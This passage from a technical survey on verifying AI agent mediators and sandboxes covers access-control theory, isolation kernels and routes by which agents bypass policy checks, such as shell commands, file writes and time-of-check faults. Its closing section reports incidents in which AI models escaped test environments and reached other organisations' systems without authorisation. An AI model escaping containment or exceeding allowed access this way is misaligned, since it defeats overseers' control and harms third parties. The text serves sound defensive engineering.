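For agents, the havoc model partly fills this role. Moon and Varshney represent the agent's model as a procedure with no body, and their verifier must account for any value of the right type that it might return. This covers every request the model can make, but not what happens after the mediator approves a shell command. The command starts a program, perhaps one that the model has just written, which runs until it finishes or something stops it. What the program can change in the meantime depends on how someone configured the sandbox.

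Suppose our agent also has a shell whose sandbox lets commands write to the workspace, and the mediator loads its allowlist from a file in that folder. One command can add Mallory to the file. The mediator then works as its programmer intended and lets the message through. The administrator can stop this attack by moving the file to a folder that the sandbox protects, without changing the mediator's code.

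A kernel sets its own boundaries. The toy kernel, for example, loads the protection registers itself, so the analyser examines the code that decides which memory a thread can reach. A mediator usually starts inside boundaries that an administrator or an installation script has set, and an analysis of the mediator's code alone would not cover them.

The attacker's transition therefore needs a parameter. Let C be the sandbox configuration, and write s ⇝_C s′ if the mediator's own code can take the machine from s to s′, or if the attacker can do so by

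- sending the mediator any action of the permitted type,
- changing anything that C leaves open to the agent's programs, or
- changing anything that the mediator's process can change, if the attacker's code is already running inside that process.

A proof for one configuration also holds for every stricter one. If C′ permits less than C, then each ⇝_C′ step is also a ⇝_C step, so the attacker can reach no new states. This is the same argument as for Theorem 1. A vendor could therefore verify a mediator once against a permissive configuration and let customers tighten it. A customer who permits more than the verified configuration does, even by opening one more folder, may lose the guarantee.

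The names of an agent's modes are a poor guide to C. In the coding agent OpenCode, the "Plan" mode blocks the built-in file editor but leaves the shell available without a mode-specific sandbox. Chen and colleagues found that, without the user's help, the agent can bring about the same 537 outcomes in this mode as in the ordinary "Build" mode. In Google's Gemini CLI, the "Plan" mode removes the shell, and the number of outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

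### Takeover of the mediator's process

Let P be the process in which the mediator runs. Call a state *inside* if the next instruction will run in P, with P's memory and credentials. Call it *genuine* if that instruction belongs to the mediator's code as its developers shipped it. Takeover is possible under C if

∃ s₀ ∈ S₀, ∃ s ∈ S : s₀ ⇝_C* s ∧ inside(s) ∧ ¬genuine(s)

This is the kernel definition with the process in place of the privilege bit, and the shortcut from the kernel proof nearly works again. Within one process, power is once more all or nothing. Code that runs there can rewrite the allowlist, reset the step counter and use the mail password. The counterpart of Assumption 1 would be:

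**Assumption 1′.** By running an arbitrary sequence of instructions inside P, one can reach any state of P's writable memory.

If this holds, any non-trivial invariant about that memory rules out takeover. "The counter never exceeds 50" is such an invariant, because an attacker inside P could write 51. This invariant did not help against the "cc" fault, but it does prove that nobody can take over the mediator. Nobody has to write a policy for this proof, so in that sense freedom from takeover is still close to an implicit property.

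It is only close, because the proof needs some facts about P's surroundings that a kernel gets from the hardware.

The invariant must concern something P can change. An operating system prevents an ordinary process from changing many things, including its process number and any sandbox rules that apply to it. If a firewall stops P from connecting to a certain port, "P has no connection to that port" remains true even after a takeover, so proving it does not rule a takeover out. As in the kernel proof, the set of states must leave out any state the attacker's code could not produce.

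Nothing outside P may write to P's memory unless the analysis accounts for such writes. On many systems, one program can attach a debugger to another that belongs to the same user. If the agent's shell commands run under the mediator's user account, with no sandbox to prevent this, a command can rewrite the mediator without exploiting any bug in it. If the analyser left this out of ⇝_C, its proof would not apply to the real system.

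Finally, "the mediator's code" has to mean whatever determines what P does. This is clear for a compiled program, but when a Python program runs, the processor executes the Python interpreter's instructions, whichever script is running. If a runtime passes text from the model to Python's *exec* function, which runs text as code, the attacker controls what P does even though every machine instruction comes from an unmodified file. For a mediator written in Python, the definition must therefore cover Python code as well as machine code. It must also cover any plugin that the runtime loads into P.

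### An effect outside the policy

The "cc" fault needs no takeover. To rule it out, we need a specification, and Moon and Varshney supply a convenient form for one. They write the policy as a predicate Π(s, a, e, s′), where

- s is the state before the step,
- a is the action that the model emits,
- e is the event that crosses the boundary to the outside world, or "no effect" if the mediator rejects the action,
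- s′ is the state afterwards.

The runtime allows an out-of-policy effect under C if the attacker can start from some s₀ ∈ S₀, move by ⇝_C, and cause a step (s, a, e, s′) for which Π is false. It is free of such effects if Π is true of every step in every possible run.

For our agent, Π is true when all of the following are true:

- e is "no effect", or it reads a file in the workspace, or it delivers a message whose recipients are all on the allowlist in s.
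- If e is an effect, the step counter goes up by one and is at most 50 in s′.
- The allowlist in s′ is the same as in s.

The message to Alice and Mallory breaks the first condition. The step limit, which was all the misleading proof covered, is now one of several conditions. Moon and Varshney point out that an ordinary invariant is the special case in which Π ignores a and e.

The definition of e has to include every recipient that the mail server will use. If e recorded only the "to" line, Π would be true of the message to Mallory, and a correct proof would miss the fault. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary at the last point where software can still refuse an action before it affects the outside world. It also requires the decision to be about the final action with all its details filled in. An agent's plan goes through several versions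 before anything happens, and a person may have approved an earlier one.

Π should also refer to effects, not tools. The property "the agent never calls the file editor" holds in OpenCode's Plan mode, but the agent can still change files through the shell.

Some requirements can't be written as Π. Moon and Varshney's method covers only what a program can determine from actions, events and state, which excludes whether a message is true.

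An attacker who takes over P can use the mail password to write to anyone, so a proof that no out-of-policy effect is possible also rules out takeover, as long as P can do at least one forbidden thing. The "cc" fault shows that out-of-policy effects are possible without takeover. Freedom from takeover is still worth proving separately, because the proof needs no policy and because a proof of Π from source code assumes that the code runs as written, which would be false if an attacker took over the process.

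### An objection from computability

Several authors argue that nobody can verify the safety of agents, even in principle. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agent systems, predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this for all programs.

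Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, construct an agent that runs a harmless program p and, if p returns, runs a dangerous program q. Anyone who could always predict whether such an agent will run q could also tell whether p halts. Limiting memory and running time makes the prediction possible but not practical, because the problem is then PSPACE-complete. Such problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows an efficient method for them.

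These results are about predicting what the agent will do. A proof about the mediator doesn't depend on such predictions, because it covers every action the model could emit. The mediator can check whether a recipient is on a list by looking it up.

Another of their theorems limits which policies are worth writing, because it shows that no guardrail can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one while allowing all the others. Approving a fixed list of tools does not help if one of them is an interpreter, since the dangerous program can be passed to it as data. A mediator therefore cannot enforce "run no harmful scripts" exactly, but it can enforce "connect only to these hosts", whatever the script computes.

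### Permissions that change

The allowlist in the example so far is fixed, but in practice users approve new addresses in the middle of a task, and agents start other agents and pass work to them. Chen and colleagues found that the general-purpose assistants that Codex and OpenCode start have as much authority as their parent agents. When permissions can change, we need to know both that the current ones are enforced correctly and that no series of permitted changes could give a permission to someone who should never have it.

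Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question with an access matrix. It has a row for each subject (an active party, such as a user or a process) and a column for each object, and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Here is one for a user, an agent and a helper that the agent can call on:

| | Report | Mail account |
|---|---|---|
| User | own, read | own, send |
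| Agent | read | send |
| Helper | none | none |

(In the full model, every subject also has a column.) The matrix changes only through commands. A command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a list of primitive operations. The primitive operations enter or delete a right, and create or destroy a subject or an object. Consider two possible commands:

- **Confer:** if x *owns* a file, enter "read" for y and that file.
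- **Pass on:** if x can *read* a file, enter "read" for y and that file.

A command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell that didn't contain it. A matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands leads to a leak. Under this definition, our matrix is unsafe for "read" once "confer" exists, because the user can give the helper read access to the report. That isn't much of a security problem, so Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. Without the user's row, nobody owns the report, so "confer" never applies and the matrix is safe for "read". If the system also has "pass on", the matrix is unsafe even without the user, because the agent can give the helper access in one step.

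For three subjects and two commands, we can see the answer by inspection. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm gives the right answer for every matrix and every set of commands. Their proof uses a matrix to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next, which keeps them in order.
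2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The subject where the machine is currently reading also holds a right that stands for the machine's internal state.
3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. Take the rule "in state q, on symbol X, write Y, change to state p and move left". The command checks that s owns s′ and that s′ holds q and X over itself. It then deletes q and X, enters Y for s′, and enters p for s.
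4. When the machine moves past the end of the tape used so far, a command creates a new subject.

The matrix leaks the right that represents the final state if and only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it does.

The fourth step depends on creating subjects without limit, as an agent does if it can always start another helper. Without any creation, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so capping the number of helpers doesn't make it easy.

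Harrison and colleagues noted that, although there is no general algorithm for deciding safety, one can still prove a particular system safe or find an algorithm for a useful class of systems. They wrote that the result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems.

Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, reviews later work on where the line falls. Together with the 1976 results, it gives this picture:

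| Restriction on the system | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Nothing is ever created | Yes, but PSPACE-complete |
| Each command performs a single primitive operation | Yes |
| Nothing is ever deleted or destroyed, and commands may make two tests | No |
| Nothing is ever deleted or destroyed, and commands make one test | Yes |
| Children never have more rights than their parents, and no two types of subject can create each other | Yes |
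| Only the take-grant rules apply | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

In a mono-operational system, each command performs one primitive operation. Whether such a system can leak a right is decidable because a command can't both create a subject and give it rights. New subjects therefore start with no rights and are interchangeable, so a search for a leak never needs more than one of them. But the restriction excludes the ordinary case of starting a helper with some permissions already in place. Harrison and colleagues called the class too restricted to model interesting systems.

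Their proof for this class also wrongly assumed that a search for leaks can ignore deletions, and several textbooks repeated the mistake. Tripunitara and Li pointed it out in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The 1976 definition compares a cell with its content immediately before the command, so deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof and argued that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had probably meant to compare with the starting matrix. A specification for an agent has to settle the same question, because a user may withdraw a permission that the agent later gets back. The informal phrase "a right it did not have before" doesn't settle whether that is an escalation. Small differences in the definition can also change how hard safety is to decide. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025), which takes up the problem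 for a newer access-control model, notes that natural versions of the 1976 question range from NP-complete to undecidable.

Researchers developed the take-grant model, which fixes the commands in advance, in response to the undecidability result. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) represents a system as a graph whose arrows carry rights. A subject with the "take" right over a node y can copy any right that y has, and a subject with the "grant" right over y can give y any right of its own. Subjects can also create objects and other subjects, and give up rights.

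One of Snyder's examples is a warning for anyone who designs delegation. Suppose a main agent has "grant" over a helper, and the helper has some right over a database. It looks as though rights can flow only from the agent to the helper. But the agent can

1. create a new object, with "take" and "grant" over it,
2. give the helper "grant" over this object,
3. let the helper grant the object its right over the database,
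4. take that right from the object.

If both cooperate, the arrow's direction doesn't matter. Between subjects, the only question is whether a chain of "take" and "grant" arrows connects them, which a computer can check quickly even though the number of new objects is unlimited. Snyder also gives a fast test for theft, in which someone obtains a right that no original owner grants. A thief can still trick an owner into helping by granting something else. An agent that reads hostile web pages could easily be such an owner.

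Designers of agent runtimes can avoid the hard cases by letting permissions only shrink as they pass down the chain. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines a scope as S = (R, A, D, X): the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, and the forbidden combinations of actions. A helper receives its parent's scope combined with that of its own role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

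Each step from parent to helper can only remove permissions and add prohibitions. Muruaga proves by induction that the resources a helper could affect are always a subset of those its parent could affect. The proof holds only if software outside the model computes the scopes and each helper's budget counts what its parent has already used.

To include such changes in our definition, we put the permissions into the state s and let Π limit how they may change. The third condition in the example, that the allowlist stays the same, is the strictest choice. Wu and colleagues use a looser condition, under which an operational policy can add to the root policy's requirements but never weaken them. Revisions that administrators make between sessions need separate treatment.

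### Harm that stays within the policy

A runtime can be free of takeover and out-of-policy effects and still do damage. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, which rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

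The compiler had authority from both its own license and the user who ran it, and no way to indicate which it was using. Agent tools often have the same problem. Suppose a tool keeps a log in a protected folder and also saves its results wherever the agent asks. The agent is allowed to call the tool, and the tool is allowed to write to the folder. If Π lists these permissions separately, a call that overwrites the log satisfies Π.

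Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) gives the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks in a programming-language setting. It relates this definition to information-flow integrity, the property that untrusted input does not influence trusted data. Definitions of this kind usually compare two runs that differ only in the untrusted input, whereas Π is about one step of one run.

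Calls that are individually permitted can also do harm in combination. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The file contains a private API key, a secret that gives access to an online service, and the agent publishes the key with the rest of the project. Adam and colleagues observed that this can happen with the model Claude 4.5 Haiku. Nobody attacked the agent, and the user had asked for both actions. A fixed policy could prevent the leak by cutting off network access, but Adam and colleagues expect that users would soon switch it off.

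*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a series of individually authorized calls whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope. The policy Π can prevent some of these cases if the state records what the agent has done so far. For example, it can forbid sending mail to outsiders after the agent has read a confidential document. The forbidden combinations in Muruaga's scopes work this way. In tests that inserted an attacker's call directly into the agent's work, these rules reduced data theft on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, from 75–100% to zero. The full system also lowered task success by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

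Muruaga's guarantee covers only the listed combinations of action *types*. The sequence "copy a file, then publish the project" can leak a key, but it is also routine in programming. To tell the two cases apart, the mediator would need information about whether the file contains a secret. Tracking rights does not solve this either, because information can move without any transfer of rights. Bishop gives the example of showing someone a document that they have no right to read. An agent does the same when it reads a confidential report and summarizes it in a message to its helper, whose row in the access matrix stays empty.

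## Finding and closing every route around the mediation layer

An attacker can cause an out-of-policy effect without running the mediator's code. A proof about the mediator covers only the calls that reach it. Moon and Varshney, for example, assume that the agent can affect the world only through their verified loop, and in a real installation someone has to ensure that this assumption holds.

Let R be the set of all routes from the agent to the outside world, M the routes that pass through the mediator, and E(r) the effects that the agent can cause by route r. Altogether, the agent can cause

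⋃ E(r) for r in M, together with ⋃ E(r) for r in R but not in M.

A proof about the mediator limits only the first part. The policy holds only if every other route is blocked or cannot cause anything the policy forbids, so overlooking one route can break it.

### Where the routes are

Our example agent may send mail only to addresses on an allowlist. Most agents have at least these routes:

| Route | How an effect can miss the mediator | What closes the route |
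|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Some second entry point starts a tool without the policy check | A single dispatcher that nothing else can replace |
| Shell | An approved command starts other programs | Limits on everything those programs can touch |
| Files | The agent writes a file that another program later runs or obeys | Write access only where no trusted program reads |
| Network | A program opens its own connection | No network except through the mediator |
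| Inherited handles | A new process receives files or connections that its parent left open | Closing them before the process starts |
| Plug-ins | Code inside the mediator's process changes its decisions | A separate process for each plug-in |
| Other processes | The agent asks a service that is already running to act for it | No access to such services |

A handle is the number a process uses to refer to a file or connection it has open. The operating system checks permissions when a process opens a file, so a process that inherits the handle can use the file without another check.

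The file route is easy to miss because its effect may come much later. Suppose the policy lets the agent edit a project's test script. The next morning, the user runs the tests outside the sandbox, and the script runs with all of the user's permissions.

*SideKernel* groups the routes out of a sandbox by where they lead. Routes to the host machine threaten the user's files and programs. Routes to other machines could let the agent send out data from the sandbox or attack outsiders. A sandbox may block one kind of route well and the other poorly.

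### Fifty-nine paths in Anima OS

Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, published an actual count. Anima OS is an experimental operating system, about 286,000 lines of Rust, with a mediator inside its kernel. Its agents run as WebAssembly, a portable program format that can reach the system only through functions that the surrounding software provides. They call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A test program inside the system lists the paths and records what checks each one:

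| Kind of path | Total | Checked by the mediator | Read-only, or reaching no protected resource | Reaching a resource unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to WebAssembly agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The totals add up, but the paper's description of the design differs from the test by one function. The description implies that 16 of the 18 functions go through the mediator and the other two are read-only.

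The six unchecked system calls are *put*, *fetch*, *kv_set*, *kv_get*, *send_msg* and *recv_msg*. Judging by their names, they cover the network, stored data and messages between programs, which is most of what an attacker would want. Son plans to close this gap in a later version. Until then, it matters for programs that run directly on the processor, since WebAssembly agents cannot make system calls.

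An earlier version of the paper claimed 123 paths, all mediated. Son withdrew that claim after rebuilding the test. The new list is less than half as long and includes paths with no check, so the old figure of 100% was not evidence that the inventory was right. A test showing that every listed path has a check cannot show that the list is complete.

WebAssembly helps with completeness because the agent's possible calls form a short, fixed list, and the system refuses to load a program that imports a function outside it. But Son limits the claim to ordinary calls, excluding kernel faults, mistakes by the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code, and some unusual cases in error handling and program loading. Nobody seems to have derived an agent's list of possible calls automatically from machine code, the way BINSEC/CODEX derives a kernel's possible jumps.

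Even on a fully mediated path, the mediator can misjudge a harmful call and let it through. The mediator in Anima OS relies partly on a small language model to judge whether a call is dangerous. In a test on fully mediated paths, it let through seven of 37 dangerous calls and blocked nine of 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it let through 27 of the dangerous calls.

### How one shell empties a narrow guarantee

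Suppose we have proved that the mail tool delivers only to addresses on the allowlist, but the agent also has a shell with network access. Although every shell command goes through the mediator, an approved command can start a program that connects to a mail server and sends mail to anyone. The theorem about the mail tool is still true, but it doesn't cover mail sent this way.

Many developers try to prevent this with a denylist, a list of forbidden commands or patterns that the mediator looks for in each command's text. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a test of 1,709 denylists from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around each list, and the researchers ran the proposals in a sandbox to see which worked. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile. A shell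 has many ways to express the same action, and a command's text may not show what the programs it starts will do.

Limiting what the command's processes can touch, regardless of the command's text, is more reliable. If the sandbox blocks the network and allows writing only in the workspace, E(shell) shrinks to changes in the workspace. We can then guarantee that the agent can only mail people on the allowlist and change files in the workspace. This guarantee is weaker than the one for the mail tool alone, but it holds for the whole agent.

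A programming agent without a network can't download libraries or read documentation, so administrators usually allow a few sites. If a code-sharing site accepts uploads, the agent can publish a stolen file there, because a rule that permits connections to the site allows uploads as well as downloads. The inventory of routes therefore has to include each permitted site and record what the agent can do there.

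### When the facts change after the check

Even on a mediated path, a correct check can fail if something changes before the action. Suppose a tool may read only files in the workspace:

1. The agent asks the tool to read *notes.txt*.
2. The mediator looks up the name, finds an ordinary file in the workspace, and approves the call.
3. A background program that the agent started earlier replaces *notes.txt* with a link to a file of passwords.
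4. The tool opens *notes.txt* and returns the passwords.

This is a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. The mediator's answer was correct at step 2, and a proof that treated the check and the action as a single step would not have revealed the problem.

To state what the proof needs, let P be the fact that the mediator checks. It checks P in state s₁, but the tool acts in a later state s₂, so the proof has to establish P(s₂). It can do this if P is *stable*, which means that

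P(s) and s ⇝_C* s′ together imply P(s′)

for every state s′ that the system can reach before the tool acts. The fact "*notes.txt* is an ordinary file in the workspace" is not stable if the agent's programs can write to the workspace. "This recipient is on the allowlist" is stable if they can change neither the list nor the message.

Designers have several ways to keep a fact from changing between the check and the action. The mediator can open a file, check it through the handle, and give the tool that handle instead of the file's name, so pointing the name at another file has no effect. It can copy a request into memory the agent cannot write to, then check and execute the copy. Or it can suspend the agent's programs until the action is finished, which is simple but slow.

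Son excludes these faults from the guarantees of Anima OS, where a tool may look up a path after the mediator has judged the text of the request. According to the paper, this is safe if the agent does one thing at a time, but not if several of its programs run at once. The proof of ASTERIOS, by contrast, allows for writes by other processor cores, so checking a value in shared memory does not establish what the next read will return.

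Some facts are outside the mediator's control. A policy might allow sharing a document with "members of the project group", while someone else manages the group on a remote server. A new member could join between the check and the share. Either the server has to check membership when it shares the document, or the policy has to specify that membership at the time of the check is enough. Human approval makes the gap longer, because minutes may pass between a person reading a request and the software acting on it.

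### Layers of isolation

Isolation closes the routes that the mediator does not see. The common forms differ mainly in how much software has to be correct:

| Form | What confines the agent | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Rules in the operating system's kernel | The host's whole kernel |
| Language runtime, such as WebAssembly | A compiler that produces only confined code | The compiler and the runtime |
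| MicroVM, a small virtual machine | A separate kernel on virtual hardware | The virtual-machine software and the host beneath it |
| Confidential virtual machine | A processor that keeps the machine's memory private even from the host | The processor, its firmware, and the software that serves the machine |

*SideKernel* lists 22 agent sandboxes, 12 of which always give the agent its own kernel. The sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build use weaker isolation that shares the host's kernel or relies on a language runtime.

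If the mediator and the agent share a virtual machine, an agent that takes over the machine's kernel also controls the mediator, however well the machine is isolated from the outside. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) therefore uses two confidential virtual machines, one for the agent and its tools and one for the mediator, the policies and the passwords. The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use by itself. Instead, it has a socket device and a file-system device, both of which the mediator's machine serves.

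This makes the inventory much shorter. The external effects of any program the agent starts have to pass through one of two devices, even if the agent takes over its own kernel. The file-system device also guards against some changes between check and use, because the mediator fixes the agent's rights to a file when it opens the file and stores them for that handle.

The guarantee depends on the hardware, the firmware and everything in the mediator's machine, including its kernel and the code behind the two devices. Abdollahi and colleagues assume, without proof, that this software handles hostile input correctly. The guarantee does not cover misuse of remote services that the policy permits. An agent could also still pass information to a cooperating host through some covert channels, such as the timing of its requests.

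Their prototype is a development board that approximates the intended hardware. On it, file access and short messages became less than 15% slower, and the socket connection lost 51% to 70% of its throughput. The authors expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks.

### The kernel method at this layer

An isolation layer is the part of an agent system most like the kernels verified in 2021. It runs with hardware privilege and the agent's programs do not, so the kernel definition of privilege escalation applies unchanged, and proving any non-trivial invariant is still enough to rule escalation out.

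This covers only part of what the mediator needs. If the agent can write to the mediator's memory, it doesn't need the kernel's privileges to get around the mediator. The isolation layer must also keep programs' memory separate, and proving that it does requires a specification of which memory belongs to which program.

Such proofs exist for seL4, for example, and now cover confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors as well, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. Two recent projects prove separation for systems in commercial use, and both work mainly from source code.

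### TickTock: proving isolation in the Tock kernel

Tock is an operating system for microcontrollers, written in Rust. It runs on Google's security chip and Microsoft's Pluton 2 security processor. These processors lack the hardware for virtual memory, so Tock uses a memory protection unit, which limits the running program to a few regions of memory. The kernel reconfigures the unit each time it switches programs.

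Rindisbacher, Johnson and colleagues (2025) set out in *TickTock* to prove that each program can access its own code, stack, data and heap, and nothing else. They used Flux, which lets programmers attach logical conditions to Rust types and checks them with an automatic solver. For example, the type for an address range can require the start to be below the end, and Flux then rejects any code that might create a range violating that condition.

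The attempt uncovered seven previously unknown bugs, five in the code that sets the protection unit and two in interrupt handling. Six of them broke isolation. In one, the kernel omitted a step and started a program with the processor still in privileged mode. This is privilege escalation as the kernel proofs define it, and it bypasses the protection unit. Rust's type system could not prevent it because the error was in assembly code.

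Another bug arose because the hardware could not always enforce the exact boundary between a program's memory and the kernel's. On these ARM processors, the size of a region is a power of two, and the kernel can switch each eighth of a region on or off. Suppose a program asks for 7,000 bytes and the kernel needs the next 1,192 bytes for its own records. Together they fill 8,192 bytes, or two regions of 4,096. The smallest piece the kernel can switch is 512 bytes, so it gives the program access to 14 pieces, or 7,168 bytes, and the last 168 bytes belong to the kernel. Tock's developers had added a check for such overlaps, but it was insufficient.

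Rindisbacher and colleagues could not state the isolation property for the original code. The function that allocated memory calculated the boundary between the program's memory and the kernel's, but returned only the start and total size. Other code then recalculated the boundary and could get a different result from the one set in the hardware. They first changed the function to return the actual boundary, then redesigned the interface. The kernel now requests a region of at least a certain size, the hardware-specific code returns the region it can actually enforce, and the kernel places its own records after that region.

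The redesign cut Flux's checking time from 5 minutes 19 seconds, more than 90% of which was spent on the allocation function, to 36 seconds. The interrupt code takes another 2 minutes 34 seconds, so developers can repeat the whole proof after each change. The new kernel is about as fast as the old one, though switching between a program and the kernel takes 0.3% longer.

TickTock has 22,131 lines of Rust and 3,603 lines of specification. More than half of the specification describes how the ARM processor behaves. Flux accepts 125 of the 2,581 functions without checking them. For 14 of these, the solver could not prove a fact that the code needed, such as that every power of two from 8 upwards is divisible by 8. Those facts were proved separately in Lean.

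To model a running program, TickTock discards everything known about the processor's registers and the program's own memory. This is the same idea as the empowered transition. But the proof covers interrupts only on ARM, and it verifies the relevant assembly instructions as rewritten in Rust functions rather than the assembly code itself, so a mistake in the rewriting could hide a fault. The proof also depends on the Rust compiler.

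An analysis of Tock's executable would remove the last two assumptions. BINSEC/CODEX is designed to report a program that starts in privileged mode, whatever language the faulty line was written in. However, an interrupt can stop Tock's kernel mid-task, and the 2021 version of the analyser did not handle such kernels.

### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, and a program called a hypervisor isolates customers who share a computer. AWS's Nitro Hypervisor also schedules the machines, runs device drivers and contains business logic, which makes it difficult to prove that the isolation holds. For computers with its Graviton5 processor, AWS therefore moved isolation into the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small new component beneath the hypervisor.

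Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes a hypervisor that still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but has lost its privileges. For anything that touches a customer's machine, it has to send a request to the isolation engine, which checks the request before acting. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, explains that the engine controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can use. An agent runtime could be divided similarly, with the complicated planning in code that nobody has to trust and a small component that performs the effects.

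The AWS team proved several properties in Isabelle/HOL, a program in which people write proofs and the computer checks every step:

- **Functional correctness.** Each verified operation does what its specification requires. It always finishes, and it never crashes or accesses memory wrongly.
- **Integrity.** An operation on one virtual machine does not change another's private state.
- **Confidentiality.** If two states of the system look the same to an observer before a step, they also look the same afterwards, apart from information that the design deliberately releases.

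The confidentiality property compares two runs, so the policy predicate Π cannot express it. For example, a program might set a public value to 1 whenever a private value is above zero. Each run looks harmless on its own, but an observer who sees the public value learns something about the private one.

The models and proofs had about 260,000 lines when AWS announced the engine in December 2025, and later grew to 330,000. According to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, they cover power management, the main operations for managing virtual machines, various utility operations, and part of the handling of memory faults and similar events. They do not yet cover device management or the virtual interrupt controller. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware.

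On such a computer, the proof shows that an agent in one virtual machine can't read or change the memory of another. This would protect the memory of a mediator running in a separate virtual machine. The proof does not cover what the agent sends over the network, so the mediator still has to control that route.

TickTock and the Nitro engine also show how much the method affects the effort of verification. Flux found most of TickTock's proofs automatically, from about 16 lines of specification per hundred lines of code. The AWS proofs for the Nitro engine establish more, including confidentiality, but people had to guide them. Both projects needed far more than the 58 hand-written lines for ASTERIOS, but the ASTERIOS proof established less.

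### What has failed in practice

Published failures give some idea of which faults matter. Rashidi confirmed four of them in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, and the vendors have fixed them all:

- In runc, a program that many container systems use, a handle left open by mistake could give a container access to the host's files.
- GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio had a flaw that allowed command injection.
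- Claude Code could run code from an untrusted project before the user had agreed to trust it.
- Claude Code could also send out data, including API keys, before the user had agreed.

The other cases come from tests of models' hacking skills. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. These models did not have to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that supplied the environment had left internet access open, although the prompts said there was none.

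In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident with the same cause. The company called the models' behavior reckless, but believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these from a case at the UK AI Security Institute. There, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorized actions.

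Sorted by cause, the ten cases look like this:

| Cause | Cases | Would a proof about code have prevented them? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the agent's own software | Copilot; two in Claude Code | Probably, if the proof covered the faulty code and the specification ruled out the effect |
| Unmediated route, through an inherited handle | runc | Not a proof about the mediator; a proof about the container software could have |
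| Fault in the isolation around a test | OpenAI's test environment | Not a proof about the mediator; a proof about the faulty component could have |
| Configuration | Four at Anthropic | No |
| Policy | UK AI Security Institute | No |

A proof about the mediator alone could therefore have prevented at most three of the ten, and proofs about the isolation software two more. These proportions may not hold in general, because the ten are only cases that somebody noticed and published. Code faults are not rare, however. Rashidi also reports that contestants at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking competition in Berlin demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, under rules that excluded attacks on unsafe or permission-free modes.

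The two Claude Code flaws resemble a time-of-check fault, because the software could act before the user's decision took effect. To catch them, a proof would have had to include the startup code rather than begin where the runtime receives its first tool call.

Even a perfect proof would not have prevented the four incidents at Anthropic, because the real configuration permitted more than the one assumed in the proof. Kernel proofs have the same weakness, so Nicole and colleagues wrote a program that checks each user image against the proof's assumptions. An agent system similarly needs to check its sandbox before every start, including by trying to connect to the internet from inside. Anthropic says careful validation of all internet access paths is one measure that could have helped.

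Anthropic's search for further cases had the same inventory problem. It first examined about 141,000 test runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. This selection missed some runs with access, including the one with the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection, without relying on its records of which environments were supposed to have one. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

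## Reducing the code to a core small enough to verify

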